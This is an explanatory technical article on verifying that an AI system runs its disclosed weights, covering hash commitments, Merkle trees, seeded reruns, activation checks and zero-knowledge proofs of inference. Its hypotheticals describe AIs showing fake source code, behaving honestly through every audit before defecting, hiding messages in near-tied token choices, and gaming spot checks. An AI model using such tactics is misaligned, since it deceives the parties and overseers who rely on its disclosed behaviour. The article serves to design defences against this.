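# Proving That an AI System Runs the Weights It Disclosed

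## The substitution problem and what must be proved

The behavior of an AI system built on a neural network depends largely on its weights, the learned numbers that, together with the network's architecture, determine what it computes. The system's owner, or the system itself, can give another party a copy of the weights file to study, run and test. But the other party can't tell from the file whether the system they are dealing with runs it. *Substitution* means disclosing one set of weights while another model produces the actions. Cryptographers, hardware designers and AI researchers have proposed ways for a *prover*, who claims to run the disclosed weights, to convince a *verifier*, who checks the claim.

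Nisan Stiennon gave an example of the problem in a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how AI systems might use cryptography to cooperate. An AI, which Stiennon calls A1, writes a program called DUPOC, or A2, which cooperates if and only if the other party cooperates. A1 shows A2 to a second AI and presents it as A1's own source code. The second AI cooperates, and A1 defects. A1 can make A2 readable and cooperative, produce valid proofs about it, and then act differently. Those proofs apply to A1 only if someone also proves that A1 and A2 are the same.

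DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") comes from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DUPOC reads its opponent's source code and searches every string up to a fixed length for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues show that no opponent can exploit DUPOC. It cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and since the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate.

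That argument needs the source code to be genuine, and the paper stipulates that each agent carries "a valid copy" of its own code. If an agent that always defects carries DUPOC's code instead, an honest DUPOC with a long enough search limit will prove that this code cooperates, cooperate in turn, and lose. The proof is still correct, but it describes a different program from the one its opponent is running.

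Theorists make this assumption openly because they want to know what transparency would make possible (the stable outcomes among such programs are called program equilibria). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, allow the "program" to be a set of model weights, and call full transparency a strong assumption. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) noted that mutual transparency between agents had yet to find practical applications. Joey Marcellino raised a separate difficulty in a short post. The "source code" of an advanced AI is likely to be a neural network, and it is unclear whether anyone could feasibly prove much about how a network behaves. Solving that problem would not rule out substitution, because a verifier could understand the disclosed file completely while the system runs different weights.

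A question posted on the forum LessWrong separates proving what code a system is running now from proving what code it will run in the future. The poster understood how AIs might send each other a link to their code, but asked what further information would convince one AI that another really runs it. One reply pointed out that what a machine is running is an empirical fact, which an observer could learn like any other. The poster then raised practical doubts: the processor on display might not be the one doing the work, someone might tamper with the readings, and someone could replace the contents of its memory afterwards.

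### Weights and the deployed system

The *deployed system* is everything that produces an agent's actions: the weights, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the network), the prompt, the memory, the rule for sampling words from the network's output, and the surrounding software. Even if the weights are genuine, changing any other part can change how the agent acts.

A prompt can change how a system behaves without any change to its weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction saying they were LLaMA, an assistant made by Meta. Asking the models who they were then became a much less reliable way to tell them apart, although some replies contradicted the instruction. An instruction to defect on a certain date could be placed in the same hidden prompt, or in a memory file that the system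 reads only when the date arrives.

A model's settings also affect its behaviour. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit meant to flag a different base model but ignore honest retuning of the same one. The audit flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small change in temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, in only 8%. But it also flagged the same model in 61% of trials when the reasoning effort changed between minimum and high. So a verifier can't infer a change of weights from a change in behaviour alone. The converse matters more between rivals, because a model's behaviour can still change substantially when its weights are proven unchanged.

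### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Before anyone can check which weights are running, both parties need to agree on which weights they mean. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing even one bit of the file gives an unrelated string. Finding two different files with the same hash should be computationally infeasible. Publishing the hash of a weights file therefore works as a *commitment*, because the publisher can't later produce different weights and claim they were the ones originally meant.

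A plain hash has one inconvenience, which is that checking any part of the file means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree removes this by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the hashes together in pairs. For a file of four blocks, B1 to B4, with H as the hash function:

```
h1 = H(0, B1)    h2 = H(0, B2)    h3 = H(0, B3)    h4 = H(0, B4)

h12 = H(1, h1, h2)                h34 = H(1, h3, h4)

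root = H(1, h12, h34)
```

The prover publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for the third block, the prover sends B3 and two hashes, h4 and h12. To check B3 without seeing B1, B2 or B4, the verifier hashes B3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If the prover altered B3, h3 and h34 change, and the result doesn't match the root.

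To prove that one block belongs to the tree, the prover must send a number of hashes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. A trillion two-byte weights, cut into blocks of about a megabyte, make roughly two million blocks, so the proof for one block takes 21 hashes, or under 700 bytes.

The 0s and 1s in the formulas distinguish blocks from internal hashes. Without them, a dishonest prover could present a false file of only two blocks, the first being h1 followed by h2 and the second h3 followed by h4, with the same root as the real file. Software documentation at pkg.go.dev (2025) lists such a marker byte as a requirement of RFC 6962, a specification for public logs of website certificates.

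A commitment can cover the adapters, prompt and software as well as the weights. The prover adds them as further blocks, and the root then fixes most of the deployed system. A commitment to the agent's memory soon goes out of date, because the memory changes as the agent works. However much a commitment covers, it only fixes data, so it cannot prove what a processor is running.

### Five claims a verifier may need

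"This AI runs the weights it disclosed" combines several claims, and a method that establishes one may provide no evidence for the others. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have agreed not to touch a shared fund before a set date, and A has published a commitment to weights W. Each of the five claims below can be false while the other four are true.

The simplest of the five things to prove is that the disclosed file is the committed one. Suppose A's machine runs only W, but the file A sends B to study contains a milder model. B then draws its conclusions from the wrong weights. If B has the whole file, it can easily catch this by hashing the file and comparing the result with the committed hash. Hashing does not settle the other four.

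The *execution claim* is that a given output came from the committed weights. This claim can be false even when no second model is running. Suppose B asks A whether it will leave the fund alone, and a few lines of ordinary code intercept the question and return a "yes" that someone typed in advance. W still makes every decision about the money, but it never received the question, so B learns nothing about W from the reply.

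The *exclusivity claim* is that no other model is running that could shape A's actions. This claim can be false even if every output comes from W and only W can move money, because a second model could write notes into W's memory, including false reports that B has already broken the agreement. B could check every output against W and find no fault. B also needs to know that no such second model is running, and evidence that W is running doesn't show that. A reply in the LessWrong discussion suggested making the other party spend its spare computing power on useless but checkable work, but this requires knowing how much it has.

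The *persistence claim* is that the system B checked will still be the one running later. It addresses the second half of the LessWrong question. Suppose everything is as A says on Monday, but A's owner loads other weights on Tuesday, well before the date in the agreement. A check done only on Monday can't rule this out, however thorough it is.

The *control claim* is that the checked system, and nothing else, controls the agent's resources. W could run alone, produce its own answers and stay in place while a scheduled script holds the key to the fund and empties the account at midnight. The exclusivity claim would still be true, because the script isn't a model, but the control claim would be false. W's promise might be sincere, in whatever sense a network's promises can be, but W would not have the control needed to keep it.

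Even a perfect proof of execution would not solve the problem in Stiennon's example. The AI could run DUPOC, pass on DUPOC's message that it will cooperate, prove that the message came from DUPOC, and then defect through another channel. To rely on the program it has seen, the second AI also needs proof of control and, if its decision today concerns conduct next year, proof of persistence.

### Why the everyday version is easier

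Substitution is already a commercial problem, because a company that sells access to a named model over the internet can save money by answering with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues treat the customer's question as a statistical test of whether the service's answers have the same distribution as the advertised model's, over the prompts the customer cares about. They also describe how a provider might hide the substitution by sending each query to the real model with probability p and to the substitute otherwise, and by raising p when the queries look like an audit.

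Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of these, 45.83% failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", the characteristic pattern in its answers. The check is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution but not proof. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing binds the advertised identity to the machine that answers, and warn that an endpoint that passes in one period may not stay consistent afterwards. In the terms used above, customers have proof of neither execution nor persistence.

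These customers can still send many requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes partial substitution as invisible in any single response and looks for it across a batch. With 200 requests, its audit caught a provider who swapped in a model from another family on 10% of queries essentially every time. A close relative of the advertised model was harder to detect. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit flagged the provider with probability 0.09 when 5% of answers were false, 0.33 at 10% and 0.73 at 25%. The test is weak when few answers are false, but in that case the provider saves little money and the customer usually loses little.

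A rival AI may need to cheat only once. Suppose a test recognised every false output it examined, which would make it far better than any of these. If a provider cheated at random on 10% of queries, 200 checks would miss the fraud less than once in a billion audits. If an agent cheated once in a million outputs, 200 random checks would miss it 99.98% of the time. The agent also has no reason to cheat at random. It can behave honestly through every test and wait for the decision that matters. A cheated customer can at least change provider, but the verifier may have no way to recover what it lost. To be safe, the verifier has to check every act that matters before relying on it. Two AI systems would probably need inspections that no cloud customer would ever get, and they might well agree to them.

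### Who counts as a trusted third party

Stiennon thought one could probably prove A1 and A2 identical by combining secure enclaves (protected regions of a processor), secure boot (a start-up procedure that accepts only approved software), audits of chip factories, and checkable proofs about chip designs. Most of these methods depend on people outside the deal. When a processor reports which software it has loaded, the verifier is relying on whoever designed the processor, built it and guarded its secret keys. If the manufacturer leaked one of those keys to the prover, the prover could make a false report look genuine.

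A *trusted third party* here means anyone other than the prover and verifier whose honesty the check depends on. This is broader than the usual sense of someone both sides deliberately appoint, such as a notary or an escrow agent. It also includes the chip maker, the auditor who inspected its factory, and the author of any checking software that the verifier hasn't examined itself. Two companies may be content to rely on the same chip maker, as they already do for most of their business, but two AI systems that distrust each other have to ask whether it favours one of them or answers to a government that does.

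## Rerunning outputs on the disclosed weights

The most direct way to check the execution claim is to repeat the computation. B has a copy of W, so when A says that W produced an output from a given input, B can run W on that input and compare the two outputs. B must still trust whoever built its own computer, but it doesn't need a report from A's hardware or an outside auditor.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, worked out a procedure for checking companies that serve open models. Between A and B it would go like this:

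1. A and B agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices).
2. A logs the input and output of each response.
3. B runs W over the input and output together, and works out which token (a word or part of a word) W would have chosen at each position.
4. B gives each of A's tokens a mismatch score and averages the scores over many tokens.
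5. B flags the batch if the average is above a threshold, which B set beforehand using runs it knew to be honest.

The seed is what makes this check strict. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In one common sampling method, the computer adds a random number to each score, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the random numbers, so apart from rounding there is only one correct choice at each position. Karvonen and colleagues define the mismatch for a token as:

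```
mismatch = (total of the token B expected) - (total of the token A reported)
```

Suppose B calculates totals of 7.31 for "yes", 7.30 for "no" and 2.10 for "perhaps". If A reported "yes", the mismatch is zero. If A reported "no", it is 0.01, which a small rounding difference could explain. If A reported "perhaps", it is 5.21, which honest runs almost never produce.

B can't let A choose the seed alone. If W would answer "yes" to B's question only once in a thousand tries, A could try a few thousand seeds, keep one that gave "yes", and pass the check. A and B can prevent this without outside help if each publishes the hash of a random number, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum as the seed.

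### Why honest runs differ

B can't simply demand identical outputs, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) runs a model by adding up huge numbers of products in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU is handling at once).

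These differences are usually too small to matter. Occasionally, though, two tokens are nearly tied, and a rounding difference changes which one is chosen and how the rest of the text continues. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same input 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, also without random sampling, and never got an exact match.

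B feeds A's own tokens into the rerun instead of generating a fresh reply, so that a flipped token causes only one small mismatch and the later tokens can still be compared.

Rounding can make even an honest rerun differ slightly, so B needs a threshold for how much difference to accept. Any threshold lets a dishonest A deviate by as much as honest hardware does and blame the rounding. For example, A could send hidden messages through its choices between nearly tied tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shared seed leaves so few acceptable alternatives that such messages can carry very little information.

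### Which substitutions the tests caught

Tests that look only at the text of the replies do worst. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, in which the weights are stored with fewer digits. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares the distribution of replies. When a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

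Text-only tests also need something to compare the replies with. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference endpoint, so its results are only as reliable as that endpoint. B doesn't need a reference endpoint because B has W.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their seeded check on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a wrong setup scores worse than a batch from the correct setup, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

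| Change from the agreed setup | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the check had to accept honest runs from different types of GPU. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

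The one-token column shows that B can rarely detect a substituted model from a single token, which is a problem because the decision B cares about may be a single "yes". The 4-bit model picked the same token as the original about 93% of the time. When the two agree, B gets the same answer W would have given, but can't tell from it which model will give the next one.

A high mismatch score doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two scored close to what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

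B can get more evidence per token if A also logs some of the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 differ.

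Honest runs on different GPUs and software never produced more than 28. Other models produced at least 125, and hidden prompts produced at least 67, even when the prompt was only a short instruction to praise tacos. The method also detected 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues doubt that the method can reliably tell them apart unless both sides use the same hardware and software.

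Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations differently and could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Detection also depends on where the verifier compares results. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) tested this on a very small Qwen model with a simulated 8-bit copy of the weights. The copy left detectable errors in steps that made up only 3.3% of the total compute when the check compared results at the ends of layers, and at least 68.1% when it compared individual matrix multiplications.

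Unlike the seeded check, an activation check can be fooled: A could let another model write the reply, then run W over the finished text and log W's activations. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a match shows only that the text and the activations are consistent, not that W produced the text. B should therefore ask for the seeded check as well, because with the agreed seed W would usually have chosen different words than the other model did.

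B should worry most about a slightly fine-tuned copy of W, which A could train to defect in one situation while behaving almost the same in every other. Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a change of model, and the DiFR experiments did not include a fine-tuned substitute. So there is good evidence that rerunning outputs detects different models and heavy quantisation, but little evidence that it detects the kind of change a rival would be likely to make.

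### Removing the noise

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of the seemingly random variation between runs is deterministic. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same software, GPU type, batch size and division of work between processors. The exception was some software for quantised models, in which parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

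A would therefore also have to log the type of GPU, the exact weights in the form it runs them, how it divided the model between processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. B could then insist on an exact match. A could also publish an ordinary hash of one late activation, since B would no longer need a fingerprint that tolerates small errors.

B doesn't need the same GPUs to do this. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several NVIDIA GPUs round numbers. In one test on a component of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, and Cankaya expects the program to extend to them.

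Exact matching would help with both weaknesses above. Even a slight change to the weights should alter the last bits of some activation, so a fine-tuned copy should fail the check. B could also reach a verdict from one short answer instead of averaging over hundreds of tokens.

The alternative is to make A's software add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for its own. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the loss arises because a fixed order prevents the GPU from using much of its parallelism. LLM-42 instead generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that doesn't match.

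Cankaya notes that a fixed order has a drawback for B. If the batch size no longer affects the output, B can't use the output to tell whether A's GPU was also handling a request that A left out of the log. Rivals might therefore prefer software whose rounding errors reveal such requests.

B also has to know that the weights being run derive from the ones A committed to. If A committed to the full-precision weights but runs a quantised copy, the two files have different hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that whoever makes the quantised copy sign a list of everything that went into it. Anyone else can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This works only if the conversion gives the same result on different machines. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, one compiler setting ensured this on the machines tested, but it was not the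 default as of September 2026.

### How many outputs to check

If B can't rerun everything, it can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of A's outputs are false and B checks k of them, with a test that never fails. The chance that all k are genuine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

```
chance of finding at least one false output = 1 - (1 - p)^k
```

If 1% of outputs are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. More generally, if a fraction p of outputs are false, B needs about 3/p checks for 95% confidence. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as A produces far more than B checks. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 0.96 probability of catching a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. If each record averages 6,000 tokens, prompt included, rerunning 3,200 records every day would take about 3 server processors,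 or at least 30 if the computation needed to imitate GPU rounding is included.

By the same arithmetic, if B's test wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs and B treats any flag as proof of cheating, B has a 95% chance of accusing an honest A within 300 checks. B can avoid this by judging many outputs together, as in DiFR, but then a single false output changes the average too little to be noticed. With exact matching, B can judge each output separately without the risk of false accusations.

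A small random sample will probably miss a rare false output. If A produces a million outputs, one of them is false, and B checks 1% at random, B has a 1% chance of finding the false one. To have a 95% chance, B would have to check 95% of the outputs.

Random checks can still deter a commercial provider from cheating. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model using computers its organisers did not trust. They paid for valid batches of work and penalised invalid ones. Providers could not predict which batches would be checked, and they had little to gain from faking any one batch. But a rival who can take an entire fund with one false output might accept a 1% risk of being caught, unless the penalty were enormous.

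B's better option is to rerun every output that could matter. Rerunning is faster than generating because A had to produce its reply one token at a time, while B has the whole text and can process every position at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times, and INTELLECT-2 reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. B still needs enough hardware to run W, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

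### The inputs have to be genuine

A rerun shows that W gives a certain output for a certain input, but not that the input was true. This check would miss a second model that feeds W false reports, as in the example of the exclusivity claim. The second model could search for a message that makes W order the transfer. B could read the report in the log, but if it seemed to come from a sensor or a stranger, B might be unable to tell that A had invented it.

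The danger comes from inputs that A makes up but logs accurately. If A instead added a secret instruction to W's prompt and left it out of the log, W's output would usually differ from what the logged input produces, and B's rerun would reveal it, as TOPLOC did with its hidden prompts.

B can narrow the problem a little. It knows what it sent to A, so it can check that those messages appear in the log unchanged. It can also require A to publish a hash of each input as it arrives, which stops A from rewriting the record later. Messages from outsiders could carry digital signatures, although B would then have to trust the outsiders. None of this helps B check A's private observations or the notes in A's memory.

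A may also have good reasons to keep its inputs secret, especially from a rival, and B can't rerun W on an input it can't see. A cryptographic proof could replace the rerun without revealing the input, but B still wouldn't know whether the input was genuine.

### A different model can behave well until it matters

Suppose that A's actions come from a model M, which sends every question to W and returns W's answer. B reruns every output on W, and they all match because W produced them. On the last day, M stops using W and orders the transfer itself. B's earlier checks were all correct, and more of them would have made no difference, because there was no mismatch to find before that day.

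Commercial providers can do something similar by running the real model whenever a query looks like an audit. For example, Karvonen and colleagues say a provider could pass spot checks made at temperature zero by running the real model only at that setting. These providers have to guess which queries are tests, but A can wait until the transfer is worth more to it than B's continued trust.

Having W doesn't solve this for B. B can simulate the last day as often as it likes and see W leave the fund alone every time, but M makes the decision on the real last day.

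If B reruns the final order, it will find the mismatch, but probably after the money has gone. To prevent the loss, B would have to rerun each order before it took effect, and the fund would have to refuse any order that B hadn't approved. Whether the fund would do so depends on who controls it, and B can't learn that from a rerun. M could also act through a channel that A never logs. To rule that out, B would have to account for all the computation at A's site.

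## Cryptographic proofs that an output came from given weights

To rerun an output, B needs the weights, hardware that can run them, and the whole input. A *proof of inference* can relax all three requirements. A does extra computation to produce a file, and B checks the file using far less than running W would take. In some schemes B sees neither the weights nor the input. If the file passes, B can conclude that the output follows from the committed weights and the stated input, with a negligible chance of error.

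### Freivalds' check

Most of the work of running a neural network is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to test a claimed product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose A multiplies a table of intermediate results X by a table of weights Y and reports the product as Z:

```
X = [1 2]    Y = [5 6]    XY = [19 22]    Z = [19 22]
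    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]        [43 51]
```

Only the bottom-right entry of Z is wrong. B picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares X(Yr) with Zr. If Z were equal to XY, the two would always agree.

```
r = (1, 1):   Yr = (11, 15)   X(Yr) = (41, 93)   Zr = (41, 94)   caught
r = (1, 0):   Yr = (5, 7)     X(Yr) = (19, 43)   Zr = (19, 43)   missed
```

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because its zero cancels the column containing the error. But a wrong product can pass the check for at most half of these vectors. If a row of Z has an error in some column, switching r's entry for that column between 0 and 1 changes the row's discrepancy, so the discrepancy can be zero for at most one of the two values. The chance that twenty independently chosen vectors all miss a wrong product is therefore less than one in a million.

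The saving grows with the size of the tables. Multiplying two 5,000 by 5,000 tables in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. One Freivalds check takes 75 million, and twenty take 1.5 billion.

B must pick r after A has fixed Z. If A knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column. All the proof systems below depend on this order.

B could check a whole answer this way, provided the arithmetic is exact. A would send every intermediate result, and B would test each multiplication and redo the steps in between, which take less computation. The amount of data makes this difficult. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the outputs of language models and reports that the system's record of a 32-billion-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion numbers. B would also see everything A's model had read.

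### Sumcheck

The *sumcheck protocol*, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets B check a product when it holds only commitments to the tables. It starts by turning each table into a formula. For a 2 by 2 table T, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the formula is

```
T(s, t) = (1-s)(1-t)·T00 + (1-s)t·T01 + s(1-t)·T10 + st·T11
```

When s and t are 0 or 1, the formula gives the entries of the table. B can also put in other numbers, such as s = 2 and t = 3, which make the result depend on all four entries. Two different tables give different formulas, which disagree at almost every point, so B can compare one number from each table instead of the whole tables. At (2, 3), the correct product gives 100 and A's false Z gives 106.

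A now has to defend 106. By the rule for multiplying tables, Z(2, 3) should equal X(2, k) × Y(k, 3), added up over k = 0 and k = 1. The exchange goes like this:

1. A sends a formula for X(2, k) × Y(k, 3) with k left open. The true formula is (5 + k)(8 + 2k), or 40 + 18k + 2k². Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100, so A can't use it. A sends 43 + 18k + 2k² instead, with values 43 and 63.
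2. B confirms that 43 + 63 = 106 and then picks a random value for k, say 4. A's formula gives 147.
3. B asks for X(2, 4) and Y(4, 3), and A has to answer in line with its commitments. The answers are 9 and 16. Their product is 144, not 147, so B has caught the error.

A could avoid being caught only if its false formula agreed with the true one at the value B picked. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most, and B picks from an enormous set. Larger tables take one round for each binary digit of k, so tables that share a side of 4,096 need 12 rounds. Sable draws its random values from a set of about 2^124 numbers. By Solberg's bound, the probability that a false claim would survive 12 such rounds is below one in 10^35.

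X holds the results of the previous layer of the network, so the answer "X(2, 4) is 9" becomes a new claim about that layer. B works backwards from the output in this way until the only claims left are about the input and the committed weights.

Y(4, 3) combines all the weights in the table, so A can't prove it by revealing a few weights from an ordinary Merkle tree. Proof systems therefore encode the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. Sable's code doubles the length of each block of weights, and changing even one weight changes more than half of the encoded block. B then checks 153 random places, and a false answer would almost certainly conflict with some of them. Because the commitment is still a Merkle root, B can recompute it from the disclosed weights instead of relying on A for it.

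### Nonlinear steps and whole numbers

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a network also uses functions such as exponentials, which would need impractically long formulas to express that way. Proof systems replace each of these functions with a table that lists the output for every allowed input. A then proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose for simplicity that the table contains single numbers, 1, 4 and 9, and that A looked up 4, 9 and 4. Then for any z,

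```
1/(z-4) + 1/(z-9) + 1/(z-4)  =  2/(z-4) + 1/(z-9)
```

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one fraction for each table entry that A used, with the number of uses as the numerator. If A had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(z − 5), and no set of counts could make the right side match. B tests the equation at a random z. For real tables, the system first uses a random multiplier to combine each input and its output into one number.

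The systems do all this arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p, which creates new ways to cheat. If A used the forbidden 5 exactly p times, the fractions would add up to p/(z − 5), which counts as zero, so the equation would hold despite the cheating. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and proving 4,096 tokens takes 108 billion lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime. Ordinary sums could also exceed p, making a false equation hold for the remainders. Sable prevents this by proving limits on the size of the numbers.

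Remainders are whole numbers, but language models normally run on rounded decimals, so Solberg converts the model to a whole-number version with every rounding step fixed. This removes the numerical noise that complicates reruns but produces a somewhat different model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, compared with 83.2% for the original.

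A must run the whole-number version, because the proof covers only that version. B should also study and test the whole-number version, because the original disagrees with it on about one token in seven.

### Removing the interaction

In the exchange above, A has to wait for B's random choices. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this. A hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result in place of B's next choice. A can't predict the hash before it has fixed its messages, so the messages still come before the choice. The exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later.

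The drawback is that A can now make attempts in private. If the hash produces a choice that would expose the error, A can alter a message and try again. If one attempt fools B with probability ε, then the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Q × ε. Proof systems allow for this by making ε extremely small. Solberg gives 2^-103 for Sable, so even 2^60 attempts, about a billion billion, would together have less than a one in eight trillion chance of success.

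Two AI systems that are already in contact could keep the proof interactive instead. B would choose its own random numbers, and A would get one attempt, which B would see if it failed. The record would convince only B, because an outsider couldn't tell whether A and B had agreed on the random numbers beforehand.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is *sound* if no prover with realistic computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. This protects B. A is protected if the proof is also *zero knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, a proof is zero knowledge if a program that doesn't know A's secrets, but may choose the random challenges in advance, could produce transcripts that look just like real ones. The real transcripts then can't reveal the secrets. A real prover can't cheat this way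 because it doesn't choose the challenges.

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. A loses nothing by this if it has already disclosed W. But the proofs also reveal some intermediate results, and B has to see the full prompt. If A's prompt or memory contains secrets, A needs zero knowledge for its inputs even though its weights are public. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) allows this by letting the verifier receive a commitment to the input instead of the input itself.

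### What proofs cost

Early systems could handle only small language models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs that each include a hash of the weights, so a customer can check that the model answering a question is the one that earned a published test score. The paper demonstrates this on a small copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

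In the same year, a system called zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on one GPU, after a one-time commitment to the weights that took 986 seconds. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, put its proofs at around 200 KB. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, aimed to expose providers who secretly use smaller models. Solberg reports that their system proved GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. Both systems keep the weights hidden.

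The systems of 2026 make different compromises:

| System | Model and text | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | One GPT-2-style layer of width 128 | 94 s, one CPU | About 6 KB | Under 2 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one GPU | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s, one GPU | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
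| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, sampled steps only | 450 s, one GPU | 8 MiB | About 11 s | Intended |

NanoZK's proofs are small, about 83 KB for a 12-layer model, but nobody has yet shown the method working on a large model. Wang ran out of memory trying to prove a full layer of width 256, and even the smallest GPT-2 model has layers of width 768. The reported time of about 14 minutes for that GPT-2 model is a projection that assumes a GPU.

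The 11 seconds for *FlashProve-Next* is a CPU time listed beside the proving time, and appears to be the checking time. A newer checking program took 10.1 milliseconds on proofs of the same size. The entry under "Weights hidden" is "Intended" because the proof that this faster version is zero-knowledge is unfinished.

The largest model Solberg mentions is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve, on which FlashProve-Next builds, proved 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds on one GPU. It hides the weights. Each proof is 18.8 MB and by default covers only one token of output.

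Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as its own software does to process it, and about 90 times as long as a fast commercial setup. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At the same rate per parameter, a proof for a model that used a trillion parameters per token would take about 47 minutes on one such GPU, if the GPU had enough memory. A could hardly afford to prove everything it does, but could prove the few outputs on which large sums depend.

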